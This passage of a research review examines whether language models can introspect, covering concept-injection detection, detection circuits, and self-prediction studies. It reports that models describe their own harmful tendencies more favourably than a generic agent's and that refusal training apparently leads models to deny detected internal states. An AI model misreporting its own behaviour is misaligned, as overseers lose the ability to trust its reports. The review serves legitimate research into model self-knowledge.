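If the models do detect something, it may not be the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts and examined the models' wrong guesses. When Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words and had little to do with the injected concepts.

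Timing supports the same conclusion. Qwen's replies usually indicated within the first few words whether it had detected something. Wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones often came later, with the average reaching 43 words at one layer. Switching off the vector before the reply hardly affected detection but made the model mention the right concept much less often, at least for injections in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects an anomaly and names the right concept only if continued steering pushes it towards that word.

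The forum post's "mismatch test" supports the same conclusion. Each of the 14 models was asked about a specific concept, with either that concept or a very different one injected. The matching concept did not produce a significantly larger shift towards yes in any model. The post presents this as evidence against introspection, while Lederman and Mahowald treat content-free detection as a limited kind of introspection.

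*Latent Introspection* provides some evidence on the other side. The model's responses carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, about half of the maximum. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering could make a concept more likely to appear in a response even if the model has not recognised it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a model with accurate detection represents its own state as unusual, or only responds to an irregularity and then reports it. Only the first would satisfy Lindsey's fourth criterion.

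### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

If post-training generally gives large models this ability, it should appear outside Claude. An independent researcher tried to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The model replied coherently at low injection strengths but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability might depend on Anthropic's own post-training.

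The attempt used only two concepts, love and text in all capitals, and ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save memory, but the choice of layer probably mattered more. The main trials injected the vector at layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way through, because that depth had worked for Claude. Further trials used layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald tested the same model at eight layers. It detected 31.7% of injections at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70, and it gave no false alarms in 50 control trials. It named the right concept in 12.9% of trials at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80.

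With a true success rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. The null result for those layers is therefore not very surprising. It shows that the best depth for one model can be nearly useless in another, but not that Llama lacks the ability.

### Locating an injection without post-training

A general tendency to say yes can bias answers to a yes-or-no question, so Hahami and colleagues also used a test where that tendency doesn't help. They injected a vector into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence contained the injected thought. With five sentences (20% chance accuracy), Llama 3B was right about 65% of the time and Llama 8B about 88%, while Llama 1B did no better than chance. Llama 8B had shown no sign of detection on the yes-or-no question.

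Those scores come from the best combination of layer and strength for each model. In a related experiment with ten sentences, Llama 8B averaged only 16.8% across all combinations, against 10% by chance. So small models can locate some injections very well, but only when the layer and strength are favourable.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B a nine-sentence version of the task at several points in pretraining. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it answers.

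| Point in training | Probe accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe scored 37.2% even before any training, when the weights were still random, so the network's architecture alone lets later positions carry forward a trace of an injection. During pretraining, the model develops the ability to use that trace in its answer. The released base model had also been through midtraining, which for Olmo includes instruction data, so ordinary web text may not be the only source of this ability.

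A base model from the same family can report where an injection occurred, with no post-training and no solved examples in the prompt, so the DPO experiments can't show that post-training is necessary for every report about an injection. Choosing the sentence where an injection occurred may be easier than saying whether one occurred, because the model only has to find the sentence that stands out from the others. To answer yes or no, it has to judge whether its state is unusual without another state to compare it with, and it has to default to "no", which post-training could plausibly teach it to do.

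However, Rubin and colleagues did not test yes-or-no detection, and their injections were different. They added concept vectors and random vectors, each four times as large as a typical activation, at the first layer. When they injected vectors of the same relative size at layer 6, the base model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. The base model might do as badly with injections in the middle layers, where Macar and colleagues tested for detection. Running both tests on every Olmo checkpoint with identical injections would show whether DPO improves the model's sensitivity or only its answers to the yes-or-no question.

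## Whether the injection detector is new or was held back

Olmo's scores can't show whether direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave the model a detector or only changed how it answers, so researchers have looked for the mechanism inside tuned models. In Gemma, they found a circuit whose final step is much weaker in the base model, which favours the acquisition hypothesis. They also found that tuned models can detect far more injections than they normally report. This seems to favour the elicitation hypothesis, but it is compatible with the first finding, because post-training could have built the detector and also taught the model to deny what it detects.

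### The detection circuit in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model's detection rate was 100% for "garlic" and 97% for "trees", but zero for "silk" and "mirrors".

A single direction that favours "yes" can't fully explain why some vectors trigger detection. If it did, reversing such a vector would favour "no", and a vector and its opposite could never both trigger detection. Macar and colleagues steered with the difference between two concepts, in both directions. When the model was good at detecting both concepts, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

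They then looked for the parts of the network responsible for detection. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a component called an MLP, which processes each position separately. In injection trials, they replaced each MLP's output with its average output when nothing was injected. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the outputs of whole attention layers in the same way had little effect.

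Macar and colleagues used transcoders to see what the MLPs were doing. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing a single state. They found two groups of transcoder features that matter for detection, which they call gates and evidence carriers.

Gates, which push the answer towards "no", lie mainly in layers 45 to 61 and are most active when nothing has been injected. In ordinary text, they activate just before the word "no" in phrases such as "can't say no" or "look no further". Injection makes them less active, whichever way the vector points, and this allows the model to answer "yes".

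Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. Each becomes more active as certain injected vectors get stronger. For example, one that responds to geological terms is active when the injected concept is "granite", and one that responds to astronomy is active when it is "constellations". Others respond to many concepts and are associated with interjections in informal text. Each carrier slightly suppresses the gates.

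A simplified example shows why the circuit needs both groups. Let x be the strength of an injection along one direction, negative if the vector is reversed. One carrier responds to positive x and another to negative x, and both suppress a gate:

gate = max(0, 10 − 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, −x))

The gate's activity is 10 when x is 0 and falls to 2 when x is 4 or −4. Each carrier covers only one direction, but the gate responds to a disturbance in either direction. In Gemma, hundreds of thousands of carriers cover many directions in this way.

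To test the circuit, Macar and colleagues reset the features in injection trials to the values they have when nothing is injected. In control trials, they gave the features their values from injection trials. The table shows how often the model then claimed to detect a thought.

| Features changed | Injection trials, features reset | Control trials, features given injection values |
|---|---|---|
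| Top 200 gates | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Rose to at most 25.1% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | Rose to about 10.5% |
| Top 200 features promoting "yes" | No meaningful change | Close to zero |

The researchers had picked the gates for pushing the answer towards "no", so some effect was to be expected. But they used the corresponding method to pick the features that promote "yes", and changing those did almost nothing. In another test, resetting all the carriers during an injection roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, so the carriers suppress it. This was true even for "monuments", which the model never detected, although injecting that concept suppressed the gate less to begin with.

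The gates matter much less for naming the concept. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%.

### The gate in the base model

Macar and colleagues looked for the same gates in the base version of Gemma. In the instruct version, the most important gate has a clear peak of activity when nothing is injected. That peak is much weaker in the base version, and a gate in layer 50 has no such peak there. Replacing the output of any single component had no meaningful effect on the base model's answers. They conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than just eliciting one that already exists.

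This is the best mechanistic evidence for the acquisition hypothesis, but the comparison favours the instruct model in several ways. The researchers applied the instruct model's transcoders to every version so that they could compare the same features. If the base model had a gate along different directions, these transcoders could easily miss it. The researchers also chose the gates for their effect on the instruct model's answers. Finally, the base model's frequent false alarms show that it has no consistent "no" response for a gate to maintain.

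The comparison also concerns gates, not evidence carriers. Many carriers probably respond in the base model too, since adding a vector for "granite" should activate a feature for geological terms with or without post-training. Rubin and colleagues found that a probe could locate an injection from a model's activations very early in pretraining, so evidence of a disturbance is available long before post-training.

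Plausibly, pretraining supplies the evidence and post-training supplies the gate. This is a version of the mixed position in which post-training does more than attach a word to an existing signal. Each carrier is weak and covers only some kinds of injection, so if nothing in the base model adds them up, the base model lacks a detector even though it has the materials for one.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, also found a separate step that controls whether a model reports an injection. They tested three instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters respectively. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a vector at one word or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". On average, the models located 54%, 44% and 66% of the injections,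 while a random guess among the positions would locate 10%. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time.

In each model, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two later heads helped select which position it reported. When Zou and colleagues restored the middle-layer heads to their normal outputs, the model reported fewer injections, even when the later heads still carried the location. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered in the larger Gemma model, so the mechanism may vary with the task and the model. Zou and colleagues tested only instruct models, so their results don't show when the mechanism develops.

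### Detection that tuned models do not normally show

Refusal training seems to make Gemma underreport injections. Macar and colleagues found that, at a fairly low injection strength, weakening the instruct model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. The gates kept their usual response pattern, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. The effect also appeared in four other models, but its size varied considerably and was smallest in Olmo.

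This doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more sensitive. Its d′ was 1.81 after the change, but its earlier d′ depends on the true rate of false alarms, which was too low to measure. If that rate was 0.1%, the earlier d′ was 1.85, so sensitivity hardly changed and only the threshold fell. If it was 1%, the earlier d′ was 1.09, so sensitivity rose. A lower threshold alone could therefore explain the result, as we would expect if refusal training had only taught the model to deny what it detects.

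Another experiment points to denial as the cause. Macar and colleagues briefly trained five instruct models on preference pairs, with about 1,000 pairs in each condition. In one condition, the preferred response said that the model had some functional counterpart of feelings, and the rejected response said that an AI has none. This training improved discrimination in all five models at the same low injection strength, with few false alarms. Training the models to sound more emotional produced many false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect.

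The same researchers also improved detection without changing any of the model's existing weights. They trained a single bias vector, a list of 5,376 numbers added to the output of one MLP in every trial. The training examples covered 400 concepts and included correct answers for trials with and without an injection. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly rose by 54.7 points. There were still no false alarms.

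The bias vector is the same in every trial, so the information about whether anything has been injected must come from the rest of the network. Because the vector has little capacity to encode a new detector, it is stronger evidence of an unused ability than ordinary fine-tuning would be.

However, the vector did not improve self-monitoring in general. It made the model's answers shorter and more assertive. Gemma's ability to notice that someone else had written part of its response fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. When a hint had changed the model's answer to an exam question, its written reasoning also mentioned the hint less often, falling from 37.5% to 21.5% of cases on MMLU and from 44.6% to 19.4% on GPQA. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector elicits one kind of report and does not broadly improve the model's knowledge of itself.

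Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, improved detection further with light fine-tuning, training a small set of added weights to detect injections. Their best model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. They argue that the training redirected an existing pathway. The model carried an injected vector through its layers in a similarly regular way before and after training, but towards different directions. Adding the vector that the original model would have produced did not trigger detection in the fine-tuned model.

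But the fine-tuned detector may not be the one that models already had. It detected vectors made by unfamiliar methods only if they pointed in directions similar to those of the training vectors, so Rivera and Africa describe it as a geometric detector, not a general anomaly detector. Their "base model" is the same model without the added weights, so it may have had training beyond pretraining.

Successful training doesn't show that a model was holding an ability back. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, that a probe could read the state where the model forms its answer, and that the model could learn to name it without error. Before this training, however, the model almost never reported the state more often than in matched controls, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points. The information was present, but the model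 may have had no readout for it until training built one.

### A signal that fades before the output

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it avoids this problem. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of a tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. With no explanation in the prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's study and a passage explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

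If we treat these averages as response rates, d′ rises from 0.13 to 2.15. Lowering the threshold alone can't produce that change, at least in the standard model of signal detection. The explanation seems to have helped information about the injection reach the answer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for this information inside the network by decoding each layer's state as if it were the final one. The signal appeared around layer 48 and was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the decoded probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

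The researchers offer three explanations for the fading, none of which they tested:

- Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities or self-awareness.
- Pretraining may have made such claims improbable, because they rarely appear in text or because the text depicts AI assistants as unable to introspect.
- The question may be so unlike anything in training that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

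Base Gemma's frequent false alarms count somewhat against the pretraining explanation, because they show that it had no strong tendency to answer "no". But Base Gemma is a different model and was tested with a different prompt.

The prompt's effect is also hard to interpret because it varies so much between models. The explanatory passage raised the average of the accuracies on injection and control trials to 69.6% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 88.6% in a larger one, but lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama 3.3 70B. In the smaller Qwen, a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well even without an explanation, and worked best after meaningless filler text. A model might answer that question from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing, without detecting the injection.

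### An anomaly without its content

The detector seems to register that something is unusual but not what it is. The wrong guesses of "apple" are one sign of this. Lederman and Mahowald found another when they replaced the model's "Ok." with the name of the injected concept. This hint helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. For example, when Qwen3-235B received the injection at layer 35, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. The out-of-place word caused no false alarms in control trials.

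Some of the detection may be inference from the text. For example, injecting "bread" might raise the probability a model assigns to text about bread. The researcher's question would then be improbable by comparison, and the model could infer from this that something has changed. Macar and colleagues report that an earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's study found that this could explain part of the effect but not all of it.

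That earlier version argued for more direct access because, at some layers, models reported injections in themselves far more often than in another model, whereas surprise at the text should have affected both answers. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in this argument. The question about another model used a longer prompt, and when they asked a model about itself in a similarly long prompt, its detection rate was just as low. When both prompts were short, a gap often remained, but the result was too sensitive to wording to rely on.

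If surprise helps the model detect injections, that part of the signal probably comes from pretraining, because G. and Lindsey found activations that track surprise in both base and tuned models. Post-training would then teach the model to treat unusual surprise as a reason to report an injected thought.

The anomaly need not come from an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt saying the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could distinguish injections from ordinary trials, often classified these prompts as injections too. They still failed to distinguish the prompts from injections when "textual manipulation" was an available answer. A model that responds to anything unusual could therefore pass the standard test.

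### Two claims about a hidden ability

The results on refusal, the bias vector and the Qwen prompt support the claim that post-training holds detection back in at least some models, meaning that the tuned model could report more than it does. Whether pretraining supplied the ability is a separate question about what the base model could do, and none of those experiments tested a base model.

Post-training could easily both create the detector and hold it back. DPO might build a gate that makes detection possible, while other training teaches the model to deny having internal states. Weakening refusal would then reveal an ability that did not exist before post-training. Gemma fits this account well. The base model doesn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, and it has at most a weak gate. The instruct model has a clear gate and detects some injections. When its refusal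 is weakened, it keeps the gate and detects many more.

The evidence also fits a base model that has a detector but doesn't use it. Macar and colleagues gave the base model a plain transcript without solved examples, and did not report training a bias vector on it. The tuned model responded strongly to such help, so the base model's failure without it is not enough to conclude that it lacks the ability.

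### What a matched test would need

To compare base and tuned models fairly, researchers could train a separate bias vector for each Olmo checkpoint on the same examples and test it on new concepts. If the base model's vector worked nearly as well as the DPO model's, pretraining must have supplied most of the mechanism. If it failed despite a thorough search for a good layer and training setting, that would support the acquisition hypothesis. A vector trained on shuffled labels would show how much of the performance comes from learning the answer format, and one trained on a randomly initialised network would show how much vector training could achieve without pretraining. The test should include a checkpoint from before midtraining, because Olmo's released base model has already been trained on assistant data.

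The base model also needs a prompt that makes the task clear. A researcher could include several solved trials, injecting vectors into some of them and writing the correct answer after each. The final trial would use a new concept so the model couldn't succeed by copying. The format used by Zou and colleagues, with ten positions and "none", would suit this well because it can measure detection and location separately and needs no other model to grade the replies. Trials that manipulate only the prompt, like those of Singh and colleagues, would show whether either model detects injections in particular.

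Matching the injections is difficult because two vectors of the same size can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes this about the random vectors that researchers use as controls, and the same problem arises when comparing checkpoints. One solution would be to choose strengths that raise each model's loss on ordinary text by the same amount. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also checked its method on a model already trained to detect steering, which reached a d′ of 5.15. A similar check would help researchers tell whether the base model can't detect injections or the test can't measure that ability.

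Finally, researchers could test the circuit's two parts separately. They would train transcoders on the base model, look for gates in it, and check whether its evidence carriers respond to injections. They could also perform an injection in the base model and copy the states just after it to the same layer of the instruct model. If the instruct model's gates then switched off, pretraining would have supplied the evidence of a disturbance, and post-training would have supplied the step that turns that evidence into a report.

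## Describing and predicting its own behaviour

Concept injection puts a model into a state it would never be in during normal use, but researchers also ask models about their ordinary behaviour. A model might predict its answer to a question, report that it likes taking risks, or explain why it chose one option over another. Researchers can then check each report against what the model does. Light training can greatly improve some of these reports. However, nearly every model in these experiments was already an assistant, so the improvement doesn't show whether the underlying ability came from pretraining or earlier post-training.

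### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked a model to predict some property of the answer it would give to a certain prompt, such as the answer's second character. They fine-tuned this model and a second one on records of the first model's answers, so that both had the same evidence about the first. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's answers to new prompts.

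Suppose the first model would continue a list of animals with "giraffe". Both models may have learned from the records that it tends to choose large African mammals, but the second still has to guess which one it would choose here. The first can work out what it would write and report that the second letter is "i". A self-advantage therefore suggests that a model is using information about itself that the training records don't contain. Binder and colleagues call this privileged access. They also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

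The advantage was limited to simple tasks. The method failed when models had to predict properties of long answers, and the training did not generalise to new kinds of question about the model, such as how easily a user's opinion would sway it. The failure on long answers is unsurprising, because a model may have no information about the end of a story before it has written the beginning.

A self-advantage could also arise without privileged access. If a model predicts behaviour from its general estimates of what is plausible, it will do best on the model whose estimates are most similar, which is itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with very similar ones, including copies trained from different random starting weights. They tested 21 open models, both base and instruct, with no extra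 training.

One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with only one of each pair grammatical. It measured each model's preference directly, as log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives to a sentence. It also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. They did not, and even within a single model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same for predicting the next word, even in nonsense sentences that have no right answer.

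Song and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier one, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. But it means that neither pretraining nor ordinary post-training had given the models Song and colleagues tested a noticeable self-advantage on questions about language.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find a self-advantage in larger models without extra training. Across four tasks, including predicting a particular word of a coming answer, models on average estimated their own behaviour better than other models did. However, the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. In another task, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade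 and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the prompt. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, so the better predictions may come from more careful thinking about the problem rather than from self-knowledge.

The same researchers also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning could produce self-prediction as a by-product. They trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary first or second words, then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" The model became better at naming the word it had learned to write, although no training example had asked about its behaviour. But they allowed it to output only the 50 words used in training. The model may have learned to produce a certain word whenever it saw a certain question, whatever else the prompt asked. Asking it to predict another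 model's first word could help rule this out.

### Naming a tendency it was trained to have

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a particular way without describing the behaviour to them. Some of the models could then describe it themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this untrained awareness unreliable, and trains a small set of added weights to make models report what they have learned.

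Song and colleagues suggest that associations from pretraining might explain the result. Text about insecure code often appears near words such as "vulnerable" and "dangerous", so training a model to write such code could make those words more likely in its answers to any related question.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in *Can LLMs Introspect?* guards against this kind of explanation. They trained two models to make choices using random weights for the features of each option, such as the price and size of a flat. In a separate conversation, they asked how much weight the model gave to each feature. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights, and their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the true values. After a second round of training, on examples of accurate self-reports, the trained models' reports reached correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 in new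 areas.

This second round also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, in areas that neither round of training had covered. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is good evidence that the training taught something more general than a list of weights. But a model may learn facts about its preferences while it learns the preferences, and later retrieve those facts as it would retrieve the capital of France. It would then describe its preferences correctly without monitoring the process that makes its choices.

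### The effect of a single added direction

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would make a model name its own tendency. They used three settings from Betley and colleagues: risky choices, insecure code, and a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first.

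Instead of changing all the weights, they trained a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. Where the original layer computes Wx from an input x, the layer with the adapter computes

Wx + α(a·x)b

Here a and b are lists of numbers learned in training, and α is a fixed scale. The adapter can only add the direction b, with a strength that depends on the input. If the strength hardly varies, a constant steering vector should have much the same effect. Bozoukov and colleagues tested this with two kinds of vector, one extracted from the adapter's effect on the activations and one trained directly. The table shows the share of responses that they classified as self-aware.

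| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in the best layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One added direction worked about as well as the larger adapters, except in the word game, where it did somewhat worse. The success of such a small change supports the elicitation hypothesis, as it did with the bias vector that improved Gemma's detection of injections. But all the models were instruct versions, and the change may have drawn on something quite simple.

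Suppose the added direction represents something like "risk". It could make the model choose risky bets and also make the word "risk" more likely in answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The report would then match the behaviour because both have the same cause, without the model having observed anything about itself. Lindsey's fourth criterion addresses this problem in concept injection. A useful control would be to ask the steered model how much risk other people like. If that answer rose too, the vector would be pushing the model towards talk of risk in general.

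The directions for different behaviours also had little in common. Bozoukov and colleagues trained separate vectors for risk and insecure code in the same Qwen model, and their cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Only 18% to 22% of the model's answers about its code counted as self-aware when they added a risk vector, and 10% or 11% of its answers about risk did when they added a code vector. Removing the components the vectors shared made little difference. If the training switched on a general faculty of self-awareness, the vectors should overlap more.

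### Tendencies that nobody trained on purpose

An assistant has many tendencies that its developers never singled out, and these matter more in practice. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict these rates across different situations. They used nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, some of them the same model with and without reasoning.

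Their main innovation was to ask the same questions about AI agents in general. If a model knows something about itself in particular, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about a generic agent do. The table gives the average correlation between the answers and the tested model's behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
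|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

In both columns, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than the alternatives did. With the exact questions, its answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The average of other models' measured behaviour predicted the tested model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.53.

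The comparison is fairest where models differ. Models mostly find the same subjects hard on tests of ability, so these tests give a model little chance to show self-knowledge. On agentic tests of whether models follow a company's policies, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model, yet self-reports were still poor, possibly because the interactions were long and the models saw only the opening.

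Asking models about "you" rather than a generic agent consistently lowered their estimates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation. Ordinary post-training could plausibly teach a model to describe itself favourably, but Blandfort and Pawar did not compare base and tuned models. They suggest that pretraining teaches models how AI assistants generally behave, and that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

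They also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at the kinds of prediction they had trained on, but the gains did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could accurately describe its earlier behaviour instead of its current behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a self-advantage in a different task. A separate model predicted the tested model's behaviour using an explanation written by either the tested model or another model that had given the same answer. The tested model's own explanations improved the predictions more in every model family. The effect appeared even in Gemma 3, which doesn't write out its reasoning, though written reasoning might explain the effect in reasoning models.

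The two results may be compatible. An explanation concerns one answer, which the network has just computed. The network does not compute at any one moment how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest, it may have no internal state to report. But the explanations came from models in different families, so Song and colleagues' objection about similarity also applies here.

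### Training models to explain their answers

If a model performs the relevant computation when it answers, training might connect that computation to the model's explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave chat models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B". They trained the models to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, predicted Qwen's answers exactly right 58.1% of the time.

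The advantage also held in the other direction. Llama was right about itself 63.8% of the time, while Qwen was right about Llama 56.7% of the time, which suggests that Qwen wasn't simply better at the task. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained the same two model families to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, using examples from real conversations. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the self-advantage evidently depends on the task.

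*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model's behaviour changes during this kind of training. For example, Qwen might originally answer A with a hint and B without it, so the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer from A to B. After training, Qwen might answer B either way. If it then says that removing the hint would not change its answer, that explanation is true of its current behaviour but false of the original behaviour it learned from.

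The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its answers. On new questions where its current behaviour differed from the original, its explanations matched the current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the original behaviour better.

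The explanations could also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations of the effect of hints with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Qwen still ended up describing itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

A model may predict what it would answer without the hint by working out its answer while ignoring the hint, which would explain much of this. If the training explanations usually agree with that answer, this rule is easier to learn than memorizing the exceptions. When the model's behaviour later changes, the result of the rule changes too. The internal evidence fits this account. Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts and found that changes that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model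 trained without the penalty.

It is less clear how closely the explanations must match the model's behaviour. When Guo and colleagues replaced some of the correct explanations with random wrong ones, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% were correct. Yet Llama's explanations worked despite matching the behaviour much less closely, perhaps because their errors were less random. Experiments that varied the learning rate also suggest that the closeness of the match doesn't determine the outcome alone.

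The model could also explain answers that it hadn't been trained to explain. The researchers taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones, and it correctly explained its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. This suggests a general connection between answering and explaining, at least within one question format. But Qwen3-8B was already an assistant, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a base model would learn the connection as easily.

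### What is known about base models

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing base models. They took features from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted each one into a model as if it were a word, and trained the model to describe what the feature responds to. Another language model scored the descriptions out of 100.

| Model that describes the features | Llama's features | Gemma's features |
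|---|---|---|
| Base version of the same model | 76.2 | 43.5 |
| Instruct version of the same model | 77.1 | 57.1 |
| A model from another family | 70.3 | 34.5 |

The second column comes from repeating the experiment with the base version of Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, the base model learned to describe its own features about as well as the instruct model did, so assistant training was unnecessary. In Gemma, assistant training helped a good deal, even though the features being described belonged to the base model. Li and colleagues attribute this to other abilities that instruction training gave the model.

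The base model also needed relatively little training. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final score, depending on the measure. This suggests that base models already have much of what they need to put their internal features into words. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier base model, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B just as well, with a score of 77.0, so the ability seems to depend on having similar activations rather than on being the same model. Describing a feature that a researcher has inserted is also closer to translation than to noticing one's own tendencies.

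No one appears to have published an experiment that involves training a base model on risky choices, or on any other undescribed tendency, and then asking it to name the tendency. Researchers could run one on Olmo's checkpoints, using the same small adapter and training data for each. A base model has no settled "I", so the data could attribute all the risky choices to one named speaker in a transcript and cautious choices to another. The researchers would then ask each speaker about risk.

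If the base model described both speakers correctly, pretraining would be enough for a model to describe a tendency it had learned. If only the later checkpoints succeeded, that would favour the acquisition hypothesis, provided the base model had learned the choices equally well and could answer similar questions about speakers whose habits the text described. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, expects the answer to vary with the kind of report. Li doubts that ordinary post-training would teach a model to locate the circuits behind its behaviour, because that training doesn't require it.

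## What each answer implies for the origin of safety-relevant properties

A developer who wants an assistant to report its uncertainty honestly, or to behave the same way in tests as with real users, has to decide which part of training to change. The elicitation and acquisition hypotheses imply different choices.

### Practical consequences

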